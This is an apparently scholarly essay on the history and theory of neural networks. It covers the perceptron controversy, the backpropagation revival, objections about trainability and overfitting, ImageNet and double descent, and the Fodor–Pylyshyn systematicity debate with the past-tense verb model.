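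Minsky himself gave both accounts of how perceptron research ended. In a 1981 profile in The New Yorker, he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". But he told Olazaran that by the time SRI changed direction in the mid-1960s, "the perceptron project was really dead".

The dates support Liu's account but can't settle the matter. Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons in public since the late 1950s, had published some of his objections in 1961 and had consulted for SRI. A researcher who left in 1965 might have been responding to failed experiments, Minsky's arguments or both. Olazaran accepts that the crisis was well advanced before the book appeared.

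Records of people's reasons at the time would be better evidence. Files at ARPA and ONR would support Olazaran if officials turned down proposals for many-layered networks by citing the limits of single-layer ones, and Liu if they cited disappointing trials. DARPA's own 1988 study of neural networks states that the agency largely abandoned the field after Minsky and Papert pointed out the exclusive-or problem. But the study came out two decades later, and its director, Widrow, had lived through the defeat, so it is more reliable evidence of what people believed in 1988 than of what officials thought in 1969.

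Neural network research continued through the 1970s in countries outside ARPA's reach, with work by researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Olazaran found that Europe's share of the field was much larger than it had been in the 1960s. This fits an institutional explanation, since failure to train the networks should have discouraged people everywhere. But much of the surviving work had turned to neuroscience and psychology and no longer aimed to build intelligent machines, as one would expect if researchers had found the machines disappointing.

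Olazaran's method also makes it hard for him to reach Liu's conclusion. He holds on principle that one side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot have caused it. No interview could therefore persuade him that neural networks lost because they worked less well, even though Widrow and the SRI researchers told him they had left the field partly for that reason. Liu explains their departure better, but Olazaran is more convincing about the years that followed, because Widrow's failure to train two layers in 1965 did not give a student in 1975 reason to think the problem was closed.

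### The other side's promises

A version of the story popular in the 1980s blamed the collapse of Rosenblatt's field on his exaggerated claims, but symbolic AI had extravagant publicity too. In 1970 a Life magazine article about Shakey quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and become incalculably powerful a few months after that.

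Minsky denied saying this. Whoever made the forecast, it was wrong, because no such machine existed by 1978. The SRI researchers also criticised the article heavily. Rosen told Olazaran that it contained "much rubbish", but thought it was good in some ways because "We got a lot of notoriety from it!" Olazaran suspects that the article helped the group get funding, which is what Yovits had wanted from the 1958 press conference.

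Overpromising did eventually hurt symbolic AI. A critical government report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts in British robotics after 1973, and ARPA cut funding for the robot Shakey. Yet researchers did not give up on symbols. Symbolic AI also included work such as theorem proving and natural language, so disappointing robots discredited only robotics. Neural networks had attracted many groups in the early 1960s, but by 1969 two of the three main ones had left the field and Rosenblatt could not find a sponsor for a large project. With so little other work under way, the perceptron's disappointing results counted against neural networks as a whole. Exaggeration alone therefore can't explain why neural networks lost their standing while symbolic AI kept its own.

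### The return of the networks

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought a few researchers together in La Jolla, California. Anderson felt they were "really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". Two years later the Parallel Distributed Processing group formed at the University of California, San Diego, around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others. Its members and a few outsiders met about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, one of the outsiders, remembered these meetings as a "revolutionary cell".

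The group combined people who had kept working on networks, such as Hinton and Anderson, with people who had become dissatisfied with symbolic models, such as the psychologist Donald Norman. In 1975 Norman and a colleague had listed features of human thought they considered essential, such as the ability to cope with missing or mistaken information. Critics dismissed the list as a dream because nobody knew how to build such a system. Norman wrote "Hurrah for our side" after seeing the same features in the group's networks.

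In 1986 the group published two volumes that presented backpropagation as a way to train many-layered networks. This supports a technical explanation for the whole episode, because Widrow and the SRI group had both named the lack of such a method as a main reason for their failure. Other circumstances also helped reopen the dispute: computing had become much cheaper, engineers were interested in machines with many processors, and symbolic programs still handled speech and common sense poorly.

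Widrow came back that same year. He went to a conference in Snowbird, Utah, where he knew nobody. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, he raised his hand and introduced himself, and then everybody wanted to hear about the old days. By the end of 1988 he had directed DARPA's study of neural networks and become president of the new International Neural Network Society.

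The field grew quickly. The first Snowbird meeting, in 1985, drew 60 people, and the one Widrow attended drew 160. A conference in San Diego drew about 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 in 1988.

DARPA's study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". The agency approved $33 million over 28 months. The programme was an early bet on scaling, and Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, openly called it a gamble. He said the belief was that large networks would perform well on large problems even though small networks had shown only small results on small ones, and he admitted that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement".

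### Minsky and Papert in 1988

Minsky spoke at the 1988 conference and began, "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." He added that he had also been wrong about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, but had not admitted it yet. Some listeners took this as an apology, but Minsky spent the rest of the talk repeating his objections to the new networks. Stephen Grossberg, who had worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, was less forgiving and wrote of Minsky and Papert's "political hostility" to his early discoveries.

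Papert answered the accusation with a version of *Snow White* in which neural networks and symbolic AI are sisters. The symbolic sister wants all of Lord DARPA's money, so she sends Minsky and Papert, as the huntsman, to kill her rival, and they bring back the heart of a pig. The pig's heart stands for their proofs, which applied to a much simpler network than the ones people thought they had discredited. Papert insists that they wanted to understand neural networks and that more than half of the book consists of findings favourable to perceptrons. This is hard to reconcile with Minsky's boast in 1981 that the book had stopped the flow of papers. Olazaran points out that by 1988 both men had an interest in playing down their part.

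Papert did not concede the technical argument, however. He cited an experiment in which a network with a hidden layer learned exclusive-or, but only after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. Enthusiasts could say that neural network research was alive, he wrote, and doubters could whisper, "But barely." He warned that the new theories might rest on "quicksand", because nobody had shown that results on toy problems would hold up at a realistic size. His demand for such evidence was fair in 1988, and the far larger networks that now translate languages and recognise faces have gone a long way towards meeting it.

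Papert also thought that the revival needed a cultural explanation. He doubted that better hardware had caused it, because the famous demonstrations ran on small computers and could have been done "with ease" in 1970. He credited the prestige of brain science, the public's vague awareness of supercomputers and a general turn towards holistic thinking. He was probably right about the hardware, at least for the smallest examples. The exclusive-or experiment needs at most a few hundred thousand steps of arithmetic, which would have taken minutes on the IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958. But this rules out only one technical cause. Researchers in 1970 had the computers but lacked a well-known way to train the hidden layer, and Papert mentions the new learning methods but passes over them.

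### Could the same thing happen in reverse?

Olazaran's mechanism works the same way whichever side wins. The winners get money and machines, their students fill the laboratories, and it becomes harder for anyone else to show that a rival approach could work. Neural networks now have these advantages. In the 1960s, computers that carried out one instruction at a time suited symbolic programs. Today's AI chips suit the huge, regular blocks of arithmetic in neural networks and do much less for programs that follow many different paths. If a small symbolic project does worse than a network that had thousands of times as much computation, the result doesn't show which approach would do better with equal support.

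In 1969, people took a result about single-layer networks to apply to all networks. People today could make a similar mistake by treating the failure of hand-written rules as proof that symbols have no place in AI, or the success of language models as proof that any neural network can be scaled up to general capability.

There are also reasons to trust the present verdict more than the earlier one. When symbolic AI won, its best-known robot moved among large blocks in a few rooms, and outsiders had to take the field's promise largely on trust. Now anyone with a phone can check whether a neural network has recognised a face or translated a menu. Dissenters also have more potential sources of funding than Rosenblatt had. LeCun, for example, has found investors for his alternative to language models, but that alternative also relies on neural networks, so his success is weak evidence about the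 prospects of someone who wants to do without them.

In 1991 Olazaran predicted that the reopened controversy would not end with either side being rejected. The prediction has proved partly right. Researchers still use symbolic methods in hybrid systems, but few now expect to build general intelligence from symbols alone.

A comparison with equal resources would help show how much of neural networks' lead comes from the method and how much from the money spent on it. DARPA planned something close to this in 1989. One of the three goals of its $33 million programme was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established techniques on problems such as continuous speech recognition. A fair comparison today would have to match engineers' time as well as computing power, which would be difficult because far more engineers now train neural networks than work on the alternatives.

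## Whether many-layered networks can be trained

Bernard Widrow's group could not train a second layer in the 1960s. Backpropagation seemed to solve that problem, and it drew researchers back to neural networks in the 1980s. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks again. They expected training to get stuck at poor weights and the error signal to fade before it reached the early layers. They also thought a network with more weights than examples would memorise the examples and fail on anything new.

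### Backpropagation through two weights

A weight in the last layer affects the output directly, so its share of a mistake is easy to work out. A weight in an earlier layer acts only through the units after it, which makes its share harder to work out. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) that the perceptron's training rule is guaranteed to work only on problems that can be solved without hidden units.

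The smallest network with a hidden unit has two weights in a row. If the input is 2, the hidden unit multiplies it by w1 = 0.5 and outputs 1, and the output unit multiplies that by w2 = 3 and outputs 3. The correct output is 2. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which here is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation works backwards from the output. For each quantity it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that quantity rose slightly.

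| Quantity | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| w2 | output's gradient × hidden unit's output = 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Hidden unit's output | output's gradient × w2 = 1 × 3 | 3 |
| w1 | hidden unit's gradient × input = 3 × 2 | 6 |

Training then moves each weight a small step against its gradient. If the step is one hundredth of the gradient, w2 falls to 2.99 and w1 to 0.44. The output becomes 2 × 0.44 × 2.99 = 2.63, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.2. More steps bring the output close to 2.

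One backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights. Estimating them by changing each weight slightly and running the network again would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes gradually. A slight change to a weight usually doesn't change a threshold unit's output at all, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The networks of the 1980s therefore replaced the threshold with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

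Several people found backpropagation independently. According to Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, the control theorists Bryson and Ho had a linear version in the late 1960s, and Paul Werbos, who attended their lectures, described a non-linear one in his 1974 thesis. According to the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning*, Werbos did not publish the idea more widely until 1982 because interest in neural networks was so low. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked it out for themselves in 1981, got poor results on the first problem they tried, and dropped it for four years. When they returned to it, hidden units learned useful features that nobody had designed. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that this ability distinguished their method from the perceptron's rule. So for about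 a decade, researchers believed many-layered networks could not be trained, although a way of training them already existed.

### Poor local minima

Following the gradient is like walking downhill in fog. The walker stops at the bottom of the nearest hollow, which may be much higher than the lowest point in the landscape. Critics of backpropagation called such hollows poor local minima and predicted that the outcome would depend on where training started. They expected the problem to be worse in larger networks, which have more complicated landscapes.

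Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three threshold units can classify a given set of examples correctly. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result from complexity theory seemed to support those who doubted that many-layered networks could be trained. But the proof concerns the worst case, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress, and it does not show that photographs or speech produce such cases.

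Rumelhart and colleagues had already reported that their networks very rarely got stuck at weights much worse than the best ones. They saw this only when a network had barely enough connections for its task, and adding a few more let training continue to better weights. On their account, larger networks should be easier to train.

The two-weight network helps show why. Its error is zero whenever w1 × w2 = 1. If both weights start at zero, the error is 2 and both gradients are zero, so training cannot begin. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the error to 1.96, while raising one to 0.1 and lowering the other to −0.1 increases it to 2.04. This point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and training from almost any random starting point avoids it. A flat point is a trap only if the error rises in every direction. If the error were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, a flat point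 would be a trap one time in four with two weights, but only about once in 10³⁰ with a hundred.

This is only an intuition, because the directions in a real network are not independent coin tosses, but results in practice have supported it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Deep learning* (2015) that poor local minima are "rarely a problem with large networks", and that these networks reach solutions of similar quality from different starting points. The objection was reasonable for the small networks of the 1980s, but the prediction that the problem would get worse with size was wrong.

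### The vanishing error signal

In the worked example, the gradient for w1 included w2 as a factor. Each further layer multiplies the gradient by another weight and by the slope of a unit's response curve. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so with weights of about 1, the gradient shrinks to at most (¼)¹⁰, or roughly a millionth, of its size as it passes back through ten layers. If it takes a hundred steps to make a given change in the last layer, it takes about a hundred million in the first. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. A factor of 1.5 per layer multiplies the gradient by more than 600 million over fifty layers, and training becomes unstable.

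The problem was worst in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at every step. Reading a fifty-word sentence is therefore like passing through fifty layers. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the effect in his 1991 thesis. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi described it further in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (1994). If a recurrent network holds a piece of information reliably despite noise, the gradient that links a later error to that information shrinks exponentially with the time between them. Such a network would thus have great difficulty learning which information to keep.

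This objection proved correct in the 1990s. Hinton said in his lecture that recurrent networks were the most exciting use of backpropagation and therefore its most disappointing failure. He also said that deep networks in general did little beyond toy examples. LeCun's convolutional networks were the exception.

Researchers got around the problem by keeping the factors close to 1. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells copy their contents forward almost unchanged. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time to model its own input, which gave backpropagation a much better starting point. Many researchers then replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the total is positive, the slope is 1, so the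 unit does not weaken the signal.

With ReLUs, carefully scaled random initial weights made the layer-by-layer stage unnecessary. Small differences in scale matter a great deal. Suppose every layer has 100 units, each receiving input from all 100 in the layer below. If the initial weights have a typical size of 0.1, the signal shrinks by about 30 per cent per layer, reaching a thousandth of its original size after twenty layers. If their typical size is 0.14, the signal stays about the same.

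Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a path along which it is multiplied by exactly 1. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft used them to train a network with 152 layers, and the transformers behind today's language models also use them. The mathematics of 1994 still holds for the networks it describes, and designers of new networks still have to plan around it.

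### More weights than examples

A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis made this worry precise in 1971. The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. For a single threshold unit with d inputs, it is d + 1. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar explain, the theory guarantees good performance on new cases only if the number of examples is large compared with the VC dimension.

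A big network easily fails that condition. The standard prediction was that a model's error on new cases would follow a U-shaped curve as the model grew. The error would first fall, because a larger model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rise, because the model would start to fit the noise. Practitioners were supposed to stop enlarging the model at the bottom of the U. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a leading textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

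Engineers in pattern recognition called the rise "peaking". According to the pattern recognition blog 37steps, for almost 25 years after *Perceptrons*, anyone who presented work on many-layered networks could expect to be asked whether they had read Minsky and Papert and whether they knew about peaking. These engineers had other classifiers that were easier to train and, by the blog's account, were glad to have good reasons to avoid perceptrons.

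### Why support vector machines won

The most successful alternative in the 1990s was the support vector machine (SVM), which Vapnik helped develop at Bell Labs. An SVM measures how similar a new case is to certain training examples and takes a weighted vote. Training sets only the weights of the vote, so there are no earlier layers for a signal to reach. The error landscape is a single bowl, so every starting point leads to the same answer. The SVM picks the boundary that separates the examples with the widest margin on either side, and Vapnik's theory linked wide margins to good performance on new cases.

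SVMs therefore seemed to avoid all three objections. Even Hinton conceded in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that they took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. Researchers who switched to them had good reasons, given the amount of data they had.

Hinton complained that an SVM is "a clever reincarnation of perceptrons", with a huge layer of fixed features and one layer of trained weights. He thought this was fine for the problems statisticians usually study, which have fewer than a hundred measurements per case, a lot of noise and a fairly simple pattern. Images and speech have far more measurements and much more structure. The groups that stayed with neural networks expected finding good features to be the hard part of those problems, and backpropagation to find better ones than people could design.

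Hinton said this in 2012, with hindsight, so two bets from 1995 are better evidence of what people believed at the time. Larry Jackel, who headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he should win anyway if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second. Both had expected theory to decide the matter, but Hinton argues that the real obstacles were slow computers and small datasets.

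In a later lecture, Vapnik argued that learning machines need smart ways of analysing data more than they need big data, according to NYU Tandon's *Prestigious AI Series Wraps up with Lecture*.

### ImageNet, 2012

Hinton estimated in the lecture that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. A later version of his list, in slides from the University of Waterloo, has millions of times too slow and thousands of times too small, so both sets of figures should be read as rough estimates. But computing power and labelled data had both grown enormously. Graphics processors, built for video games, could do the repetitive arithmetic of a neural network many times faster than ordinary processors. The ImageNet project had used online workers to label millions of photographs.

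In the 2012 ImageNet contest, entries sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the system's five best guesses. The winner, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed image features.

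The winning network, now known as AlexNet, had eight trained layers and about 60 million weights. The first five layers were convolutional, which means they applied the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. The last three connected every unit to every unit in the layer below. The network used ReLUs and trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. To limit overfitting, its designers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. The 15.3 per cent error rate came from averaging the predictions of several such networks, but a single one, at about 18 per cent, would still have won easily.

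Schmidhuber objects to treating 2012 as the turning point. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* points out that convolutional networks on graphics processors had already won a traffic-sign contest in 2011. Their error rate was half that of human participants and a third that of the nearest artificial rival, a system LeCun had co-authored. The winning system came from Schmidhuber's own laboratory, so he has an interest in the matter, but he is right about the order of events. ImageNet was a broader test, and there a neural network beat the hand-designed features that most computer vision researchers then relied on.

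Backpropagation and convolutional layers were both more than twenty years old by then. The newer ingredients were ReLUs, dropout, graphics processors and the dataset. Although the contest could not isolate how much each contributed, it showed that a deep network could be trained on a realistic problem, which the first two objections had made doubtful.

### Double descent

AlexNet had about fifty weights for every training photograph, so by the usual reasoning it should have overfitted badly. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels and found that standard convolutional networks could learn them perfectly, which is possible only by memorising. With the true labels, the same kinds of network did well on new photographs, even though they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set.

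A small calculation shows how extra weights in a model can help. Suppose someone weighs a 1-kilogram bag of sugar twice on unreliable kitchen scales. The scales show 1.0 kg when the kitchen is at 10 °C with the window shut, and 1.2 kg at 11 °C with the window open. The task is to predict the reading at 0 °C with the window shut. Neither the temperature nor the window affects the reading, so the right answer is 1 kg. The table gives the best fit for models of increasing size, with temperature in tens of degrees and the window counted as 0 when shut and 1 when open.

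| Model | Weights | Prediction at 0 °C (kg) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A constant | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Constant and temperature | 2 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Constant, temperature and window | 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

With two weights and two readings, only the formula −1 + 2 × temperature fits exactly, and it turns a small measuring error into an absurd prediction. With three weights, infinitely many formulas fit both readings. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, 0.49 + 0.51 × temperature + 0.15 × window. This formula spreads the measuring error over several small weights, and the error on the new case falls by three-quarters.

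This pattern is called double descent: the error on new cases falls, rises to a peak at about the point where the model can only just fit its training data (the interpolation threshold), and falls again as the model grows further. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) uses methods from physics to explain double descent as a phase transition, an abrupt change like the freezing of water. In the sugar example, the second descent does not go below the first minimum, but in large neural networks it often does.

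Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in 2019. Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and LeCun co-wrote another early paper on it in 1991. Evidence against the U-shaped curve was therefore in print before SVMs became popular. The effect is not limited to neural networks. The talk *Fit Without Fear* presented results in which kernel methods, the family that includes SVMs, also fit their training data exactly and still predict well. If too much capacity had been a fatal flaw in neural networks, it should have been one in kernel methods too.

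Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke found a reason why networks may even need to be large. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes their proof that a smooth fit, in which small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output, takes roughly as many weights as the number of examples multiplied by the number of measurements in each. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million weights.

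### What theory can explain now

Zhang and colleagues concluded that deep learning required a new theory of generalisation, the ability to do well on new cases. They wrote that nobody had found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple. Wilson disagrees. He thinks decades-old theory is enough, provided that one stops judging a model's complexity by its number of weights. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise, but when the data lie on a straight line, it fits a straight line because the penalty is smaller. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions.

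The measure he proposes is how far a trained network can be compressed. Suppose that a code fixed in advance can describe the network in K bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 8 percentage points. At a million bits, the limit exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The formula does not include the number of weights. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to guarantee that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

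This meets the demand for a precise measure, but the calculation requires compressing a trained network, so engineers cannot use it to predict whether training will produce a compressible one. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks tend to end up more compressible than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question.

One possible reason is that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a training method that picks at random from all the weights that fit the data. They prove that it still generalises if a small network could explain the data, because each small solution corresponds to a vast number of settings of the large network. Suppose a network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, with about 9 million weights, and one 10 units wide and 3 layers deep could explain the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms,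 their bound on the error is then 300,000 (10 × 3 × 1,000 × 10) divided by the number of examples.

The proof also allows for some wrong labels, but its guarantee is then weak. When a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly that fraction multiplied by the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1 per cent of its labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also has to assume that a small explanation exists. No theorem about networks can establish whether photographs or language have one, because that is a fact about the world.

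In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) separate the directions in which training changes a network's outputs from those in which it changes almost nothing. They prove that noise in the second group cannot affect predictions on new cases. In the first group, real patterns push the weights the same way at every step, while noise pushes them back and forth. After 10,000 steps, a steady push of one unit per step adds up to 10,000, but random pushes of the same size typically add up to only about 100. In an experiment, they calculated the changes in a network's outputs on test data from the changes on training data, and the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones. The calculation requires a record of the training run, so it is more useful for explaining a finished run than for forecasting a new one. They also used the theory to modify the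 training rule, which made networks move from memorising to generalising five times faster on tasks where that change normally comes late.

Other results depend on idealised networks. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) summarises the best-known one, the neural tangent kernel, in which an infinitely wide network trains, under certain conditions, like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. This helps explain why gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks. But a fixed kernel means fixed features, and advocates had preferred deep networks to SVMs because deep networks learn their own features.

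The explanation Jackel predicted is therefore still incomplete, 26 years after his deadline. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict such a theory but call present understanding "primitive" and say that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the regularities researchers know usually hold only in closely related settings.

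The old worry about having more weights than examples often does not apply to language models, because many of them, as Wilson notes, are not overparametrised. Their developers have enough text to increase weights and data together, and they use measured scaling laws to decide how much of each to add.

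## Whether networks can learn rules and recombine what they know

A network can do well on new cases that resemble its training examples without having learned the rule behind them. Such a network will fail when a familiar part appears in an unfamiliar place. In 1988, as backpropagation was drawing researchers back to neural networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thinking does not have this weakness and that connectionism cannot explain why.

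### The argument from systematicity

Systematicity means that anyone who understands one combination of parts also understands its recombinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book could easily know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

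The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is as systematic as language. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbols explain this. If the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different order, a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. Connectionist networks do not build their representations out of reusable parts. They have only units that excite or inhibit one another.
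4. At the level of thoughts, therefore, the mind is not a connectionist network.

In a symbolic system, a single rule might allow any noun phrase to be followed by "loves" and then any noun phrase. Since "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, the rule yields "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". A network might instead have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that "John as lover" would then be no more related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle", so it would be a coincidence if the network could represent both.

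Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred the argument from systematicity to an older one, which starts from the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected that claim, citing sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and replied that people easily follow other long chains of clauses, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But the argument from systematicity doesn't depend on the claim about infinity. It requires only that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "The girl loves John".

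Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists one option, which was to build a symbol-processing machine from network units, just as engineers can build one from transistors. But the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would merely implement them. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism fails either to explain systematicity or to offer an alternative to symbols.

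The dilemma is serious for a psychologist who wants to do without symbols, but much less so for an engineer. A network that implemented symbols and reached general capability would be a success for neural networks, even if it undermined connectionist psychology. By this argument, networks would be a dead end only if they couldn't be systematic at all.

### Disputes over the premises

The premise about networks drew the quickest replies. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations. The best-known method is Paul Smolensky's, published the same year. It represents each thing and each role as a list of numbers, then multiplies the thing's list by the role's list. Suppose the lover role is the pair (1, 1), the loved role is (1, −1), and John and the girl each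 have two units to hold the pair for their role.

| Thought | John's units | The girl's units |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| The girl loves John | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

To find the lover, the network multiplies each person's pair by (1, 1) and adds the two products. For the first thought, John gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the girl gets 1 − 1 = 0, so John is the lover. No unit stands for "John as lover", and the same procedure works for any person in either role. In Smolensky's full version, the people are also patterns spread over shared units.

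Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that only the activity of the units can cause anything. In their view, the "parts" are a mathematician's description of that activity, whereas a symbol in a computer's memory really is there for the machine to act on. They added that connectionists had to explain why minds are always systematic, not just show that a network could be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen models that their designers or others had proposed as answers, and finds it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

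Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, because a symbolic system needs the right rules just as a network needs the right weights. A symbolic grammar could have one rule for noun phrases before the verb and another for those after it, and so accept "John" only as a subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage like this, but that evidence is about children, and a badly written symbolic program could still have the gap.

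The premise about thought is hardest to deny for simple cases like John and the girl, but it may not always hold. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that nobody would find an animal that could learn to choose a square larger than a triangle but not a triangle larger than a square. They allowed exceptions for figures that an animal may recognise as a whole, such as the outline of a predator. If people also store some familiar combinations whole, a good model of the mind should have some gaps.

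### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often start by saying "went", then switch to "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". They also say "ricked" when told that "rick" is a verb. Many psychologists took this as evidence that children learn the rule "add -ed" and for a while apply it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that made similar mistakes without containing the rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms without a plan as balls of wax press on each other.

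The network's input was the sound of a verb, coded as overlapping triples. "Came", for example, has three sounds, which give three triples: the start of the word with the first two sounds, all three sounds, and the last two sounds with the end of the word. Because there are tens of thousands of possible triples, each unit stood for a broader type, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the breath. Each of the 460 input units was connected to each of the 460 output units, giving 211,600 weights. The network was trained with Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, so this prominent model of the connectionist revival had only one trained layer. A separate program turned the output back into a word.

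Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Its performance on the common irregular verbs was good at first, fell when they added the new verbs, and then recovered. By the end of training, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. They then tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For "weep" it produced both the correct "wept" and "weeped", and it also produced "catched" and "digged", as a child might.

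Some of the network's answers for the 72 regular verbs in the test were much stranger. It could give more than one candidate for each verb, and a candidate counted only if its strength passed a threshold.

| Verb | Candidates |
|---|---|
| mail | mailed, membled |
| tour | toured, toureder |
| type | typted |
| jump | none |

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted 24 failures among the 72 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had accepted a verb as correct if the right form was among the network's candidates, which gave 60 successes. The stricter count is a better measure of whether the network had mastered English, since no adult hesitates between "mailed" and "membled". Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the errors by noting that young children in a classic experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince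 replied that a theory must also explain the adult speakers those children become.

They traced many of the failures to the network's design. The network had nothing that stood for "any verb stem", so it had to learn feature by feature that most of a verb stays the same in the past tense. Reversing a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", was as easy for it to learn as leaving the word alone, yet no human language forms words by reversal. The triples also lost information. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes *albal*, "straight", from *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", but the two words contain exactly the same triples.

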